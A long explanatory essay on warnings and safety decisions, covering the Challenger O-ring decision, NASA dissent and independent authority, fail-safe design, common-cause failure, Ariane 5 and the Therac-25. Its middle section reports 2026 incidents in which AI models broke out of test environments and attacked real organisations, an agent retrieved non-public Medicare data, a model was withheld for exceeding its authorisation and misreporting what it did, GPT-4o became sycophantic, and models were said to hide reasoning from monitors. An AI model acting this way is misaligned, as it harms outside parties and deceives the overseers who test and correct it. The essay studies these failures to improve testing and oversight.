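The four coldest of the 24 flights were all among the seven with damage. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of this would be only about 1 in 300. The damaged flights alone show no obvious pattern, because four were cold and three were warm. Air temperatures give a similar result. According to extracts from the commission's findings in the Los Angeles Times (1986), damage occurred on 4 of 21 launches in air of 61°F or warmer and on every launch in colder air.

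The 1 in 300 figure slightly overstates the evidence, because an analyst can choose where to divide warm from cold after seeing the results. The commission went further and called damage almost certain below 65°F. That is a strong conclusion to draw from four flights, since all four could easily show damage even if the true rate were one in two. All 24 flights had landed safely, so the full table could not have proved that cold seals would fail completely. But it would have rebutted the claim that temperature made no difference, and Thiokol needed only that to justify a delay.

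Neither NASA nor Thiokol had done this analysis before that night. The engineers had a few hours to prepare their case, and some of their charts were handwritten. An organisation that routinely plots data from every flight will not have to discover such a pattern the night before a launch.

### Client pressure or gradual acceptance?

The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at Marshall's urging and "to accommodate a major customer". That customer, NASA, had awarded Thiokol a cost-plus contract worth an estimated $800 million. Thiokol had won the competition on price in 1973, when NASA's evaluators ranked it last of four bidders on design, development and verification but first on cost. The House Committee on Science and Technology found that NASA's drive to reach 24 flights a year had created pressure throughout the programme.

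The timing is the best evidence that the client's reaction mattered. Thiokol ran no new tests during the thirty minutes it spent off the line. Mason testified that the discussion had brought out an earlier test, in which a ring sealed even after engineers cut away 0.125 inches of it, but that test had nothing to do with cold. Mulloy cited two tests at 30°F in which a ring had sealed quickly enough. Those were more relevant, although engineers had run them in a test device, not a real joint.

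Mason said NASA's remarks had made little difference to him, and Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider. Both had obvious reasons to say so. A better objection is that a purely selfish Thiokol manager should have wanted to wait, because losing a Shuttle would hurt the company much more than delaying a launch. Boisjoly had warned in July 1985 that if Thiokol did not solve the seal problem soon, it might lose the contract to a competitor, or NASA might lose a flight.

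The sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004) offers a different explanation in *Theorizing disaster*. She chose Challenger as an example of organisational misconduct, then worked through transcripts of 160 interviews and drew on an archive of more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents. In the thirteenth month, she discovered that three controversial decisions, which the commission had treated as rule violations, had followed NASA's rules. She concluded that the disaster came from "mistake, not misconduct".

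Vaughan calls the process behind the mistake the *normalisation of deviance*. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes it as the way departures from a norm gradually become ingrained in an organisation. Engineers and managers had together come to accept seal damage. In a passage from her book quoted by Times Higher Education, Vaughan writes that they developed an understanding that let them "carry on as if nothing was wrong".

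The history of the seals supports her. The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the rings. On the second Shuttle flight, in 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into one, and NASA kept flying. By 1984 NASA was predicting a worst case of 0.090 inches and was reassured by a test in which a ring sealed after losing 0.095 inches, which left a margin of about 5 percent. In April 1985 a ring in another joint, at the nozzle, lost 0.171 inches and never sealed. NASA blamed the way technicians tested that joint for leaks, changed the test and kept flying. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared this to Russian roulette, because each safe return encouraged NASA to lower its standards a little more.

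But not everyone accepted the problem. Marshall's own engineers called the joint's design "completely unacceptable" in 1979. In October 1985 Robert Ebeling, who managed motor assembly at Thiokol, began a report on the slow progress of the seal repairs with the word "HELP!" People who were worried also helped treat the problem as routine. That December, McDonald asked NASA to close its files on the seal damage, although Thiokol had not finished the repair. When the commission's chairman asked Brian Russell, the engineer who had drafted the request, why he wanted to close an unsolved problem, Russell said, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's head of engineering had wanted to clear old problems off the list, so the request reflected the client's wishes as well as gradual acceptance of the damage.

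Late on 27 January, Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole Shuttle programme, to tell him that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes in rough seas. He did not mention the seals. The omission looks like concealment, although Mulloy testified that his level had resolved the matter and that no rule required him to pass it on. Aldrich thought that the programme's requirements obliged managers to report critical problems to him. If Mulloy sincerely believed that the seals were no longer an issue, his silence fits Vaughan's account and shows that a manager's sincerity does little to ensure that safety concerns reach his superiors.

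Vaughan's explanation works better for the years before the launch, when nobody had to force engineers to accept each new level of damage. It also explains why NASA's managers found a 53°F limit so surprising. The client's displeasure is a more convincing explanation for why Thiokol changed its answer in half an hour. The two explanations are compatible, and Vaughan includes economic and political pressure among the forces that shaped what people at NASA regarded as normal.

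### Most warnings are not followed by an accident

Investigators study the warnings that came before accidents but seldom those that came before uneventful flights, which makes overruling an engineer look more reckless than it usually is. After the nozzle seal failed in 1985, Marshall placed a formal constraint on further launches. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row, all of which returned safely. On the morning of the Challenger launch, NASA went ahead despite Rockwell's concern about ice, and the commission determined that the ice had played no part in the accident.

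If managers overrule 100 warnings, each with a 1 in 20 chance of being right, about 95 of the flights will land safely and the managers will seem to have shown good judgement. Their decisions to launch the other five will seem unforgivable, although they made all 100 decisions on equally good evidence. The outcome of one flight therefore cannot establish whether overruling a warning was misconduct. Nor do the 95 safe landings make overruling such warnings a good policy, because on the earlier figures each launch carries an expected loss of $150 million, while waiting would cost $1 million.

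Boisjoly accepted that managers may listen to an engineer and then decide otherwise. It is fairer to judge managers by how they handle an objection than by what happens later. Thiokol's managers did badly by that standard, because Kilminster read NASA a statement that did not mention that engineers still opposed the launch. Mulloy testified that he knew nothing of what had been said while Thiokol was off the line.

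### Independent authority and formal dissent

An independent technical authority is a group of engineers who control technical requirements and any exceptions to them, but are not responsible for the schedule or the budget. The Challenger accident shows why this might help. The same manager imposed the launch constraint and waived it six times, and neither Aldrich nor his superior knew the constraint existed.

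Organisational independence does not guarantee a different opinion. Hardy belonged to Marshall's engineering directorate, not the booster project, yet he said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation against launching. He discussed the data with several advisers while Thiokol was off the line, and none of them disagreed with him.

NASA set up a new safety office at its headquarters after Challenger. Seventeen years later, in February 2003, the Shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry, killing another crew of seven. Insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam had come off on most earlier flights and that NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance matter. It also found that engineers who wanted pictures of the wing in orbit had to prove there was a danger. Managers did not pursue the requests, and one engineer wrote a blunt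 email of protest but never sent it.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had not corrected the organisational causes of the Challenger accident. Safety staff still depended for much of their funding on the programmes they were supposed to check, so their independence was mostly nominal. The board recommended a technical authority with its own funding from headquarters and no responsibility for cost or schedule.

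A formal dissent procedure lets engineers appeal a decision to more senior managers. Under the procedure NASA adopted later, someone who disagrees with a decision can ask for a review. The two sides write up the facts together, along with their reasons, and present them to the next level of management. The nearest equivalent in 1986 was the question at the end of the conference about whether anyone disagreed. To object, an engineer in Utah would have had to contradict his own vice president in front of the company's biggest client. Asking engineers for written opinions before their managers speak would be easier on them and would leave a record.

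In June 2006, under NASA's new arrangements, its chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against the next Shuttle launch because foam might damage the spacecraft. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their reasons and overruled them. The two officials did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the Shuttle was damaged. The flight landed safely. The procedure did not change the decision, but it brought the objection to the person responsible, along with a plan in case the objectors were right.

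Telling senior managers about the engineers' objections might not have stopped the Challenger launch in 1986. William Lucas, who ran Marshall, told the commission that he would have objected if he had known how strongly Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch. But he also admitted hearing on the morning of the launch that some people at Thiokol had at first recommended waiting for 53°F, and he had accepted Kilminster's signed statement as the answer to their concern.

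### Stopping work and speaking out

Stop-work authority lets a person halt a job without first convincing others that it is unsafe. It suits a crew that sees a crane about to lift too much, because the danger is visible and a pause does little harm. The number of accidents it prevents is hard to measure because nobody can be sure what would have happened if the work had continued.

Thiokol had, in effect, the authority to stop the launch. Hardy had said he would not fly against its advice, and Marshall's deputy Shuttle manager had told his superior the same thing earlier that evening. But the veto belonged to the company, so four managers could give it up while their engineers were still objecting. A stop-work rule for a decision like this would have to specify which engineers may call a halt and who outside the project may lift it.

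The code of the American National Society of Professional Engineers requires members to notify their employer or client, and any other appropriate authority, if their judgement is overruled in circumstances that endanger life. Boisjoly and Thompson told their employer. McDonald also told NASA's managers that he would not want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry. They answered that it was not his concern and that they would pass his points on as advice. He refused to sign the recommendation to launch, so Kilminster signed it. None of them telephoned Aldrich. When a member of the commission asked Ebeling whether he had voiced his belief that Thiokol should stop shipping motors, he replied, "Unfortunately, not to the right people." A code would be more useful if the client gave every contractor's engineers, in advance, the name and telephone number of the person to notify.

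Whistleblower protection works mostly after the event. McDonald alerted the commission to the telephone conference, according to the Online Ethics Center. Thiokol moved him to a lesser job and restored him only under pressure from Congress. American law now forbids NASA's contractors from punishing employees who tell certain officials, including those who oversee the contract, about a substantial danger to public safety. That makes speaking up less risky, but an employee who has a doubt but no proof, such as someone at an AI company who thinks a model needs more testing, may still be unsure of being protected.

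Vaughan's *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* reviews research on whether penalties deter organisations from breaking rules, and finds weak or mixed results. In one set of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, only two showed signs of anyone carefully weighing the costs and benefits beforehand. The threat of punishment can influence a manager who is tempted to approve a launch despite knowing it is dangerous, but it will do little to change the mind of one who believes the launch is safe because flights have returned safely with damaged seals for four years.

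## Warnings, deadlines and missing information in AI testing

Thiokol's engineers faced a customer's launch schedule. An AI company usually has no outside client and sets its own release dates, which it can often change without breaking a contract, but delay is still expensive. In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to sell shares to the public within a year, according to The Irish Times, and Chinese start-ups had competitive models. Both pressures gave the executives who controlled release dates strong reasons to keep to them.

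An AI company becomes a client when it hires another firm to test its models. It then has to tell the testers what they need to know and find out what they have assumed.

### Two employees' emails

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman revealed the emails in the New York Times article *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*. According to the full article, which DT Next reprinted, executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures.

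The reporters saw the messages, so the evidence for the warning does not depend on anyone's memory. The claim that nothing changed afterwards is less well supported, because it comes from employees who spoke anonymously. The article doesn't identify the executives who replied or specify what monitoring the employees wanted, so readers cannot judge how much work they were asking for. The article mentions that the Times is suing OpenAI over copyright. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them, but recognises "a need to move faster".

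The article does not show that better monitoring would have prevented the attack. In a later incident, on 20 September, a model that was supposed to be offline during training reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Monitoring can cut an incident short, but a fast system can do a lot before it is stopped.

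After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to strengthen isolation, network controls and monitoring. For its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI monitored complete records of the model's work, including its written reasoning. It also required an alignment evaluation, which checks whether the model behaves as intended, before staff could use the model. The two employees had probably identified a real gap, and closing part of it earlier might have required a delay of a few weeks.

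### Two decisions about release

In April 2025, OpenAI had also released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, despite its testers' doubts. It began the release on a Thursday, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. The model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. On Monday the company started to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

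OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the company's decision to release a sycophantic model update. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly identified sycophancy, and the release process had no test for it. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' reaction, and now describes this as "the wrong call". The software developer Willison (2025) considers trusting the metrics over the testers the biggest mistake.

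The users' reaction was poor evidence, because people tend to like a model that agrees with them. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the trial measured something close to what the training had rewarded. OpenAI thinks that training on these ratings helped weaken the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

Suppose that 1 update in 10 makes a model too flattering, and that testers sense something wrong in 60 percent of these faulty updates and 15 percent of the sound ones. If they voice a doubt, the chance of a fault rises from 10 percent to 31 percent. Suppose also that a trial with users goes well for 90 percent of faulty updates, because users like flattery, but for only 70 percent of sound ones. If the two signals are otherwise independent, a good trial raises the chance of a fault further, to 36 percent. OpenAI treated the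 good trial as a reason to discount the testers' doubts, but for this fault it was a slight reason to take them more seriously.

OpenAI was still reasonable to worry about relying on hunches. In the same example, testers would object to about 20 updates in every 100, and two-thirds of those updates would be sound. This is a reason to follow an objection with a few more days of testing, a short delay, rather than cancel every update that feels odd. OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block future launches, even when the evidence was subjective and the metrics looked good.

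On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had improved on "laziness" but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain as saying that safety always involves "a trade-off". In this case, a model that keeps trying when a task gets hard may also be more likely to continue when it should ask permission.

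OpenAI may have learned from GPT-4o, but the two decisions differ in other ways. In 2025 the testers had only a feeling, whereas in 2026 they had results from tests for the specific fault. OpenAI was also under much more pressure to be careful in 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop the company from training new models without independent oversight. Releasing another model that exceeded its instructions could have harmed OpenAI far more than a late product.

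Testing a model can be dangerous even if the model is withheld from the public. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, began in a test. OpenAI also planned to use the same base model, the version before final training, for later members of the GPT-6 family.

The news site Axios talked to more than two dozen people and reported that by November 2026 many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic doubted that their companies could control their unreleased models. According to Daily Sabah's summary of the report, some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. One concern was that models increasingly hide their reasoning or give explanations meant to satisfy the people checking them. If they do, the monitoring that the two OpenAI employees wanted will become less useful as models improve.

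Some staff also feared that executives would put commercial interests first. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that it might hold back a release even at a commercial cost. Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security, according to Business Today. By these accounts, both companies accept some delay, but neither specified a test result that would make it stop.

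### Who was to check the internet connection?

Irregular, an Israeli company, builds simulated computer networks in which AI models try to break into fictional companies, so that developers can find out how dangerous the models would be in the wrong hands. In 2026, models from four developers reached the systems of real organisations during its tests, because the test machines had a connection to the internet. (Some press accounts also link Irregular to the attack on Hugging Face, but Hamit (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*, reports that this happened in a separate OpenAI evaluation.)

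| Developer | Made public | Explanation it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | A misunderstanding with Irregular, and a misconfiguration that neither had noticed |
| OpenAI | 4 August | A misconfigured test environment; it did not blame Irregular |
| Meta | 5 August | "A misconfiguration by Irregular" |
| Google | 18 September | The model thought the real websites were part of the test |

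The fullest account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic assumed the machines were sealed off and told its Claude models, in their instructions, that they were in a simulation without internet access. The models therefore mistook real systems for part of the exercise.

If Irregular meant the machines to have internet access and Anthropic thought they would have none, the machines worked as Irregular intended and the specification was at fault. If both companies meant the machines to be offline, someone set them up wrongly. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* does not make clear which happened. It describes the access as unintentional, but adds that controlled access is sometimes critical to a realistic test. Irregular also plans a clearer process for agreeing each test's set-up and assumptions with its customers,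 which suggests that the written specifications had been too vague. CTech reports that OpenAI is likewise reviewing how it agrees on internet access and the limits of a test.

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular identifies anyone who was responsible for checking the connection before a test began. Anthropic says that careful checks of every route to the internet, live monitoring and a closer reading of the records could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, and that both companies could have done more. It is now treating the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is a sensible rule for a client, because when two companies share a check, each can easily leave it to the other. Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that Meta, by contrast, blamed its contractor.

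The connection mattered more than it would have in ordinary use. Anthropic had removed the filters and monitoring that accompany its public models to measure what the models could do without them. Claude still had its safety training, but the test's isolation was the main protection left for people outside it.

Checking that the test machines were cut off from the internet would have been much easier than searching the records for incidents afterwards. Trying to open an outside web page from a test machine would probably have exposed the problem in a minute. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found the three incidents in just six of them. Someone reading 1,000 runs at random would have had only a 4 percent chance of finding any of the six, and would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95 percent chance. Irregular points out that the search is also hard because the model is supposed to be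 attacking something, so the records of such a test are full of suspicious behaviour.

Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, which can involve thousands of simulations. No published account attributes the error to haste. But a client that wants results in two days should make sure the contractor has checked the environment beforehand, because there will be little time to do so once the test starts.

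Irregular made a second mistake in one scenario by giving its fictional company a name that matched a real web address. Irregular says it normally checks for such matches but missed this one. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who complains that Irregular offers other explanations too, such as the obscurity of the address and the chance that someone registers a matching one later. His complaint is fair, because rechecking names before every test, as Irregular proposes, directly solves only the problem of later registration.

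The false instruction to Claude does not fully explain the incidents, because one older model, Opus 4.7, kept going after recognising that the systems were real, while Anthropic's newest model stopped. Google says its Gemini model stopped in all three of its cases. Anthropic cautions that a few uncontrolled incidents cannot show that newer models behave better. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) treats the affair more as a failure to manage a supplier than as evidence about the models. That fairly describes how the models got out, but we cannot blame a supplier when a model carries on after recognising its mistake.

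Each of the four developers had arranged its own tests, but an error by one contractor, Irregular, affected them all. They cannot easily punish Irregular by switching to another contractor, because few organisations can run such tests. OpenAI and Anthropic were still working with Irregular in August, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026).

Irregular told the developers about the problem in late July, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Google made sure that the three companies its model had entered were informed, but it confirmed the breaches publicly only in September, after the Wall Street Journal had uncovered them. Its reason, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), was that the model had done no damage. Private notice may be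 enough for the companies affected, but it does not help other developers, who could have used the information to check their own tests. Anthropic had begun its search only because OpenAI had gone public about Hugging Face.

### Telling the Australian government

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the incident and at least 29 days after OpenAI knew about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) bases these dates on documents released to the Australian parliament.

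OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before reporting, but accepted that it is better to report partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI was reviewing billions of runs and has since notified more than 100 organisations. Anthropic had only three organisations to contact and notified them three days after identifying the incidents, although it could not immediately reach one of them.

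But a first warning needed only the name of the portal, the date and the fact that the agent had got in. Services Australia confirmed on 15 September that the portal had a weakness, so other intruders could presumably have exploited it while OpenAI was gathering facts. The agency had not noticed the breach, and Kwon agreed that it might never have found out without the email. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

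The message also took a long time to reach anyone senior. OpenAI sent it to an address meant for tips from the public, where it went unnoticed for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email. Australia is considering compulsory reporting of such incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome, but a deadline would help only if the rule also specified whom to contact. The government was also considering whether the breach had broken Australian law, and possible liability gives a company another reason to delay reporting until its lawyers approve.

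### Protection for staff who report dangers

An AI company's employees may know about a weak test months before any outsider does. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most powerful models from punishing certain employees for reporting a danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what the company is doing about the report.

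An employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a "catastrophic risk". That means a risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. The two OpenAI employees might have struggled to show that poor monitoring posed a danger on that scale. A breach of the act could be easier to prove, because the act requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and an employee could show that a test departed from it.

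The act covers only employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents, so a product designer who sees the same evidence may not be protected. It does not protect disclosures to reporters, and it does not seem to cover the staff of contractors such as Irregular. California's general whistleblower law covers more employees, but mainly when they report a suspected breach of the law, and careless testing of a model is not necessarily illegal.

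There is little evidence yet of how well SB 53 works. The attorney general does not have to publish anonymised summaries of employees' reports until 2027. The staff whose concerns reached the press in 2026 used other routes, such as emails to executives, group chats and anonymous interviews. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and said publicly that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives". A colleague wrote that Coxon had taken "the group chat public". Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments.

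Resignations may influence a company more than complaints do, because experienced researchers are hard to replace. Several senior safety staff had left OpenAI by August, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety group Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left if the company had not paused training, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But employees who resign lose access to test records, so they can no longer warn their managers about the next test.

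## Fail-safe design

Reporting rules and dissent procedures work only if someone notices a danger and someone else acts on it in time. Engineers can reduce this reliance on people by making a system *fail-safe*, which means designing it so that a failure brings it to a safe state. For example, if a train's brakes come on automatically when an air hose breaks, the train will stop without anyone having to report the break.

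### The order of preference

*MIL-STD-882C*, an older edition of the US military's safety standard, ranks the ways to deal with a hazard. Designers should first try to design it out, then add safety devices, then warnings, and rely on procedures and training last. The current edition also lists the options in order of decreasing effectiveness, but the Department of Defense applies that order within the limits of cost, schedule and performance. The table shows how the order might apply at the pump station, with safety devices split into three kinds.

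| Measure | At the pump station | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | A pump that cannot reach 10 bar | Nobody fitting a bigger pump later |
| Make loss of power or signal lead to the safe state | Pumps that run only while the trip sends them a current | The switch opening when the current stops |
| Add an interlock, which blocks a dangerous action | Pumps that cannot start while the outlet valve is closed | The sensor that detects the valve's position |
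| Add independent protection | A relief valve | The valve being big enough and not sticking |
| Warn the operator | An alarm at 8 bar | Someone being there to answer it |

A smaller pump costs nothing extra if the designer chooses it at the start, but replacing an installed pump is expensive. Adding an alarm is much cheaper by then, so a client that considers safety late will tend to buy add-on protection such as alarms. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015), a Norwegian study of oil and gas installations, reports a growing trend of adding instruments to make up for a lack of inherently safe design. One of its examples is a trip that protects a vessel or pipeline too weak for the pressure it might meet.

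### Brakes and valves

On most trains with air brakes, compressed air in a pipe along the train keeps the brakes off. Each carriage also has its own tank of compressed air. When the driver lets air out of the pipe, a valve on each carriage uses the air in the tank to apply the brakes. If the train breaks in two, the pipe breaks as well, the pressure falls, and both halves stop. In a simpler design, the driver would send air down the pipe to apply the brakes, and the same break would leave the rear carriages with no brakes at all. (The tanks leak slowly, so a parked train also needs handbrakes.)

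Air pressure or electricity holds a fail-safe valve in its working position against a spring, which moves the valve to a safe position if the supply fails. The designer has to choose the safe position for each hazard. A valve that feeds gas to a burner should close when its supply fails, but one that feeds cooling water to a hot chemical reaction should usually open.

A spring cannot move a valve to its safe position if the valve has rusted in place. HSE warns that valves, switches and similar parts are often the least reliable part of a trip system, and suggests moving them slightly during normal operation to reveal faults.

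Removing power is enough to control some hazards, but others need continued action, such as emergency cooling. HSE notes that this kind of protection depends heavily on supplies of electricity, air or water, so losing one supply can disable several protections at once. The tsunami disabled the cooling at Fukushima Daiichi in this way.

### When stopping is dangerous

An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its essential controls have to be *fail-operational*, meaning they keep working after a failure. That requires spare equipment, a way to detect which part has failed and a way to switch over quickly enough. The spare also needs its own power supply and wiring, or one fault could disable both the spare and the original.

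Two channels are often too few. If one sensor shows an aircraft's nose rising and the other shows it level, a computer can detect the disagreement but can't identify the faulty sensor. It could hand control to the pilots if they have time to work out what has happened. With three sensors, the computer can ignore the one that disagrees and keep operating. If one of the remaining two then fails, the computer again can't identify the faulty one.

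Australia's military aviation regulator, DASA, does not allow designs in which a single failure in a safety-critical function could be catastrophic. The rule does not apply to civil airliners, but the 737 MAX software that relied on one sensor would have been hard to defend under it.

### How much does a second channel help?

Suppose the pump station has two trips, each of which fails on 1 percent of demands. If they fail independently, both will fail together on

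0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

of demands, or 1 in 10,000. But one flood could disable both, or a technician could set both wrongly on the same afternoon. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. In the usual model, a fraction β (beta) of each channel's failures has a cause that affects both. If β is 10 percent, the chance that both fail is

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.00108

or about 1 in 900. The second trip still makes the station roughly nine times safer, but the simple multiplication promised a hundred times.

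If the common cause disables all three trips, adding a third identical trip reduces the chance of total failure only from 1 in 900 to 1 in 1,000. Halving β to 5 percent would reduce that chance to about 1 in 1,700 with just two trips. The water company would therefore do better to spend its money on making the two trips different, for instance by using a different type of sensor in each or running their cables along separate routes.

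Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six installations to estimate β for different equipment:

| Equipment | β assumed before | β suggested by the study | Chance that two channels at 1% both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure relief valves | 5% | 11% | 1 in 850 |
| Shutdown valves | 5% | 12% | 1 in 780 |
| Gas detectors | 7% | 15% | 1 in 640 |
| Fire dampers | 5% | 20% | 1 in 480 |

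The last column applies the suggested values to the pump station's 1 percent. For shutdown valves, the old value of β would have given 1 in 1,700, underestimating the danger by about half. The new values are averages and may not fit a particular plant. Some installations had no common-cause failures in some equipment groups, while others had a great many. Deciding whether two failures had the same cause also takes judgement, although the researchers discussed the failures with operating staff.

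### A shared specification

Different sensors and separate cables cannot protect two channels from a mistake in their shared specification. If the water company buys trips from two manufacturers but gives neither manufacturer the examiner's report that lowered the vessel's limit to 8 bar, both trips will act at 8.5 bar, as specified. That is too late to keep the vessel within its limit, and because the fault affects both channels, its β is 100 percent.

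Europe's Ariane 5 rocket lost all guidance information about 30 seconds after lift-off on its first flight in 1996. It carried two units for measuring its motion, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996). The software was practically the same as on the earlier Ariane 4. The new rocket's flight path produced a number too large for that software to handle, and both units shut down. ESA's *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report* attributes the loss to specification and design errors in the software. Two separately written programs might also have failed if both teams had worked from Ariane 4's flight path.

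Shutting down a faulty unit makes sense when the other unit is working. But for a rocket in flight, an imperfect measurement may be better than none, so ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* includes a rule that no sensor may stop sending "best-effort data". The rocket's self-destruct system was properly fail-safe and fired as designed when the electrical links between the boosters and the main stage broke. Destroying an uncrewed rocket that has lost control is about the safest outcome for people on the ground.

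### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation machine for treating cancer, made by the government-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs these events from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files.

The machine could treat a patient with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed an electron beam about 100 times stronger than electron treatment did. The beam struck a target to produce X-rays, which then passed through a filter that spread the dose. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each treatment. The main hazard was that the strong beam might come on with the turntable in the wrong position.

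An earlier model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits to prevent such accidents. AECL decided not to duplicate all of these on the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. One programmer had written that software over several years, starting from the software of the still older Therac-6 and using some routines from the Therac-20. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, without explaining why.

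On 21 March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She corrected the entry within eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets, and the software did not register the change. The beam stayed at its X-ray setting while the turntable moved to the electron position. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and indicated an underdose. She pressed a key to proceed, and the machine fired again. Later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180. The patient died five months later.

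The beam overwhelmed the detectors, which then gave a falsely low dose reading. This is the opposite of fail-safe design, because a severe overdose looked like an underdose.

The Therac-20 contained the same software error. A physicist at the University of Chicago noticed that fuses and breakers on his Therac-20 tripped whenever new students used it, and he traced this to their unusual ways of editing the data. The error was only a nuisance because the hardware circuits kept the beam off every time. The machine's good record therefore showed that its interlocks worked but was weak evidence about its software. AECL reused some of that software without all of the interlocks.

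### How AECL responded to reports

After the first overdose, in Marietta, Georgia, the clinic's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could fire an unspread electron beam. AECL's engineers told him it could not. After the second, in Hamilton, Ontario, they suspected a faulty switch on the turntable but could not reproduce the fault. AECL redesigned the switch arrangement and claimed the new one was at least 100,000 times safer, although it later admitted it could not be sure of the cause.

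A consultant, Canada's radiation regulator and the Hamilton clinic's lawyer all asked for a device to check the position of the Therac-25's turntable independently of the computer. AECL did not install one then. When a hospital in Yakima, Washington, reported a suspicious burn, AECL replied in February 1986 that the machine could not have caused it and that there had apparently been no similar injuries.

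AECL's engineers also failed to reproduce the fault at Tyler, and the hospital put the machine back into use. Four days later it gave another patient an overdose, which killed him within three weeks. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could produce the fault at will, and found that it depended on how fast she typed. AECL then wrote to users, telling them to remove the cursor-up key and tape over its contacts. The US Food and Drug Administration objected that the letter did not describe the defect or the hazard.

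In January 1987 a different software error caused another overdose at Yakima. The program counted its checks in a variable with a maximum of 255, so the count returned to zero on every 256th pass, and at zero the program skipped the turntable check. A tester who pressed the button at a random moment had a 1 in 256 chance of catching the error, and would have needed about 770 attempts for a 95 percent chance.

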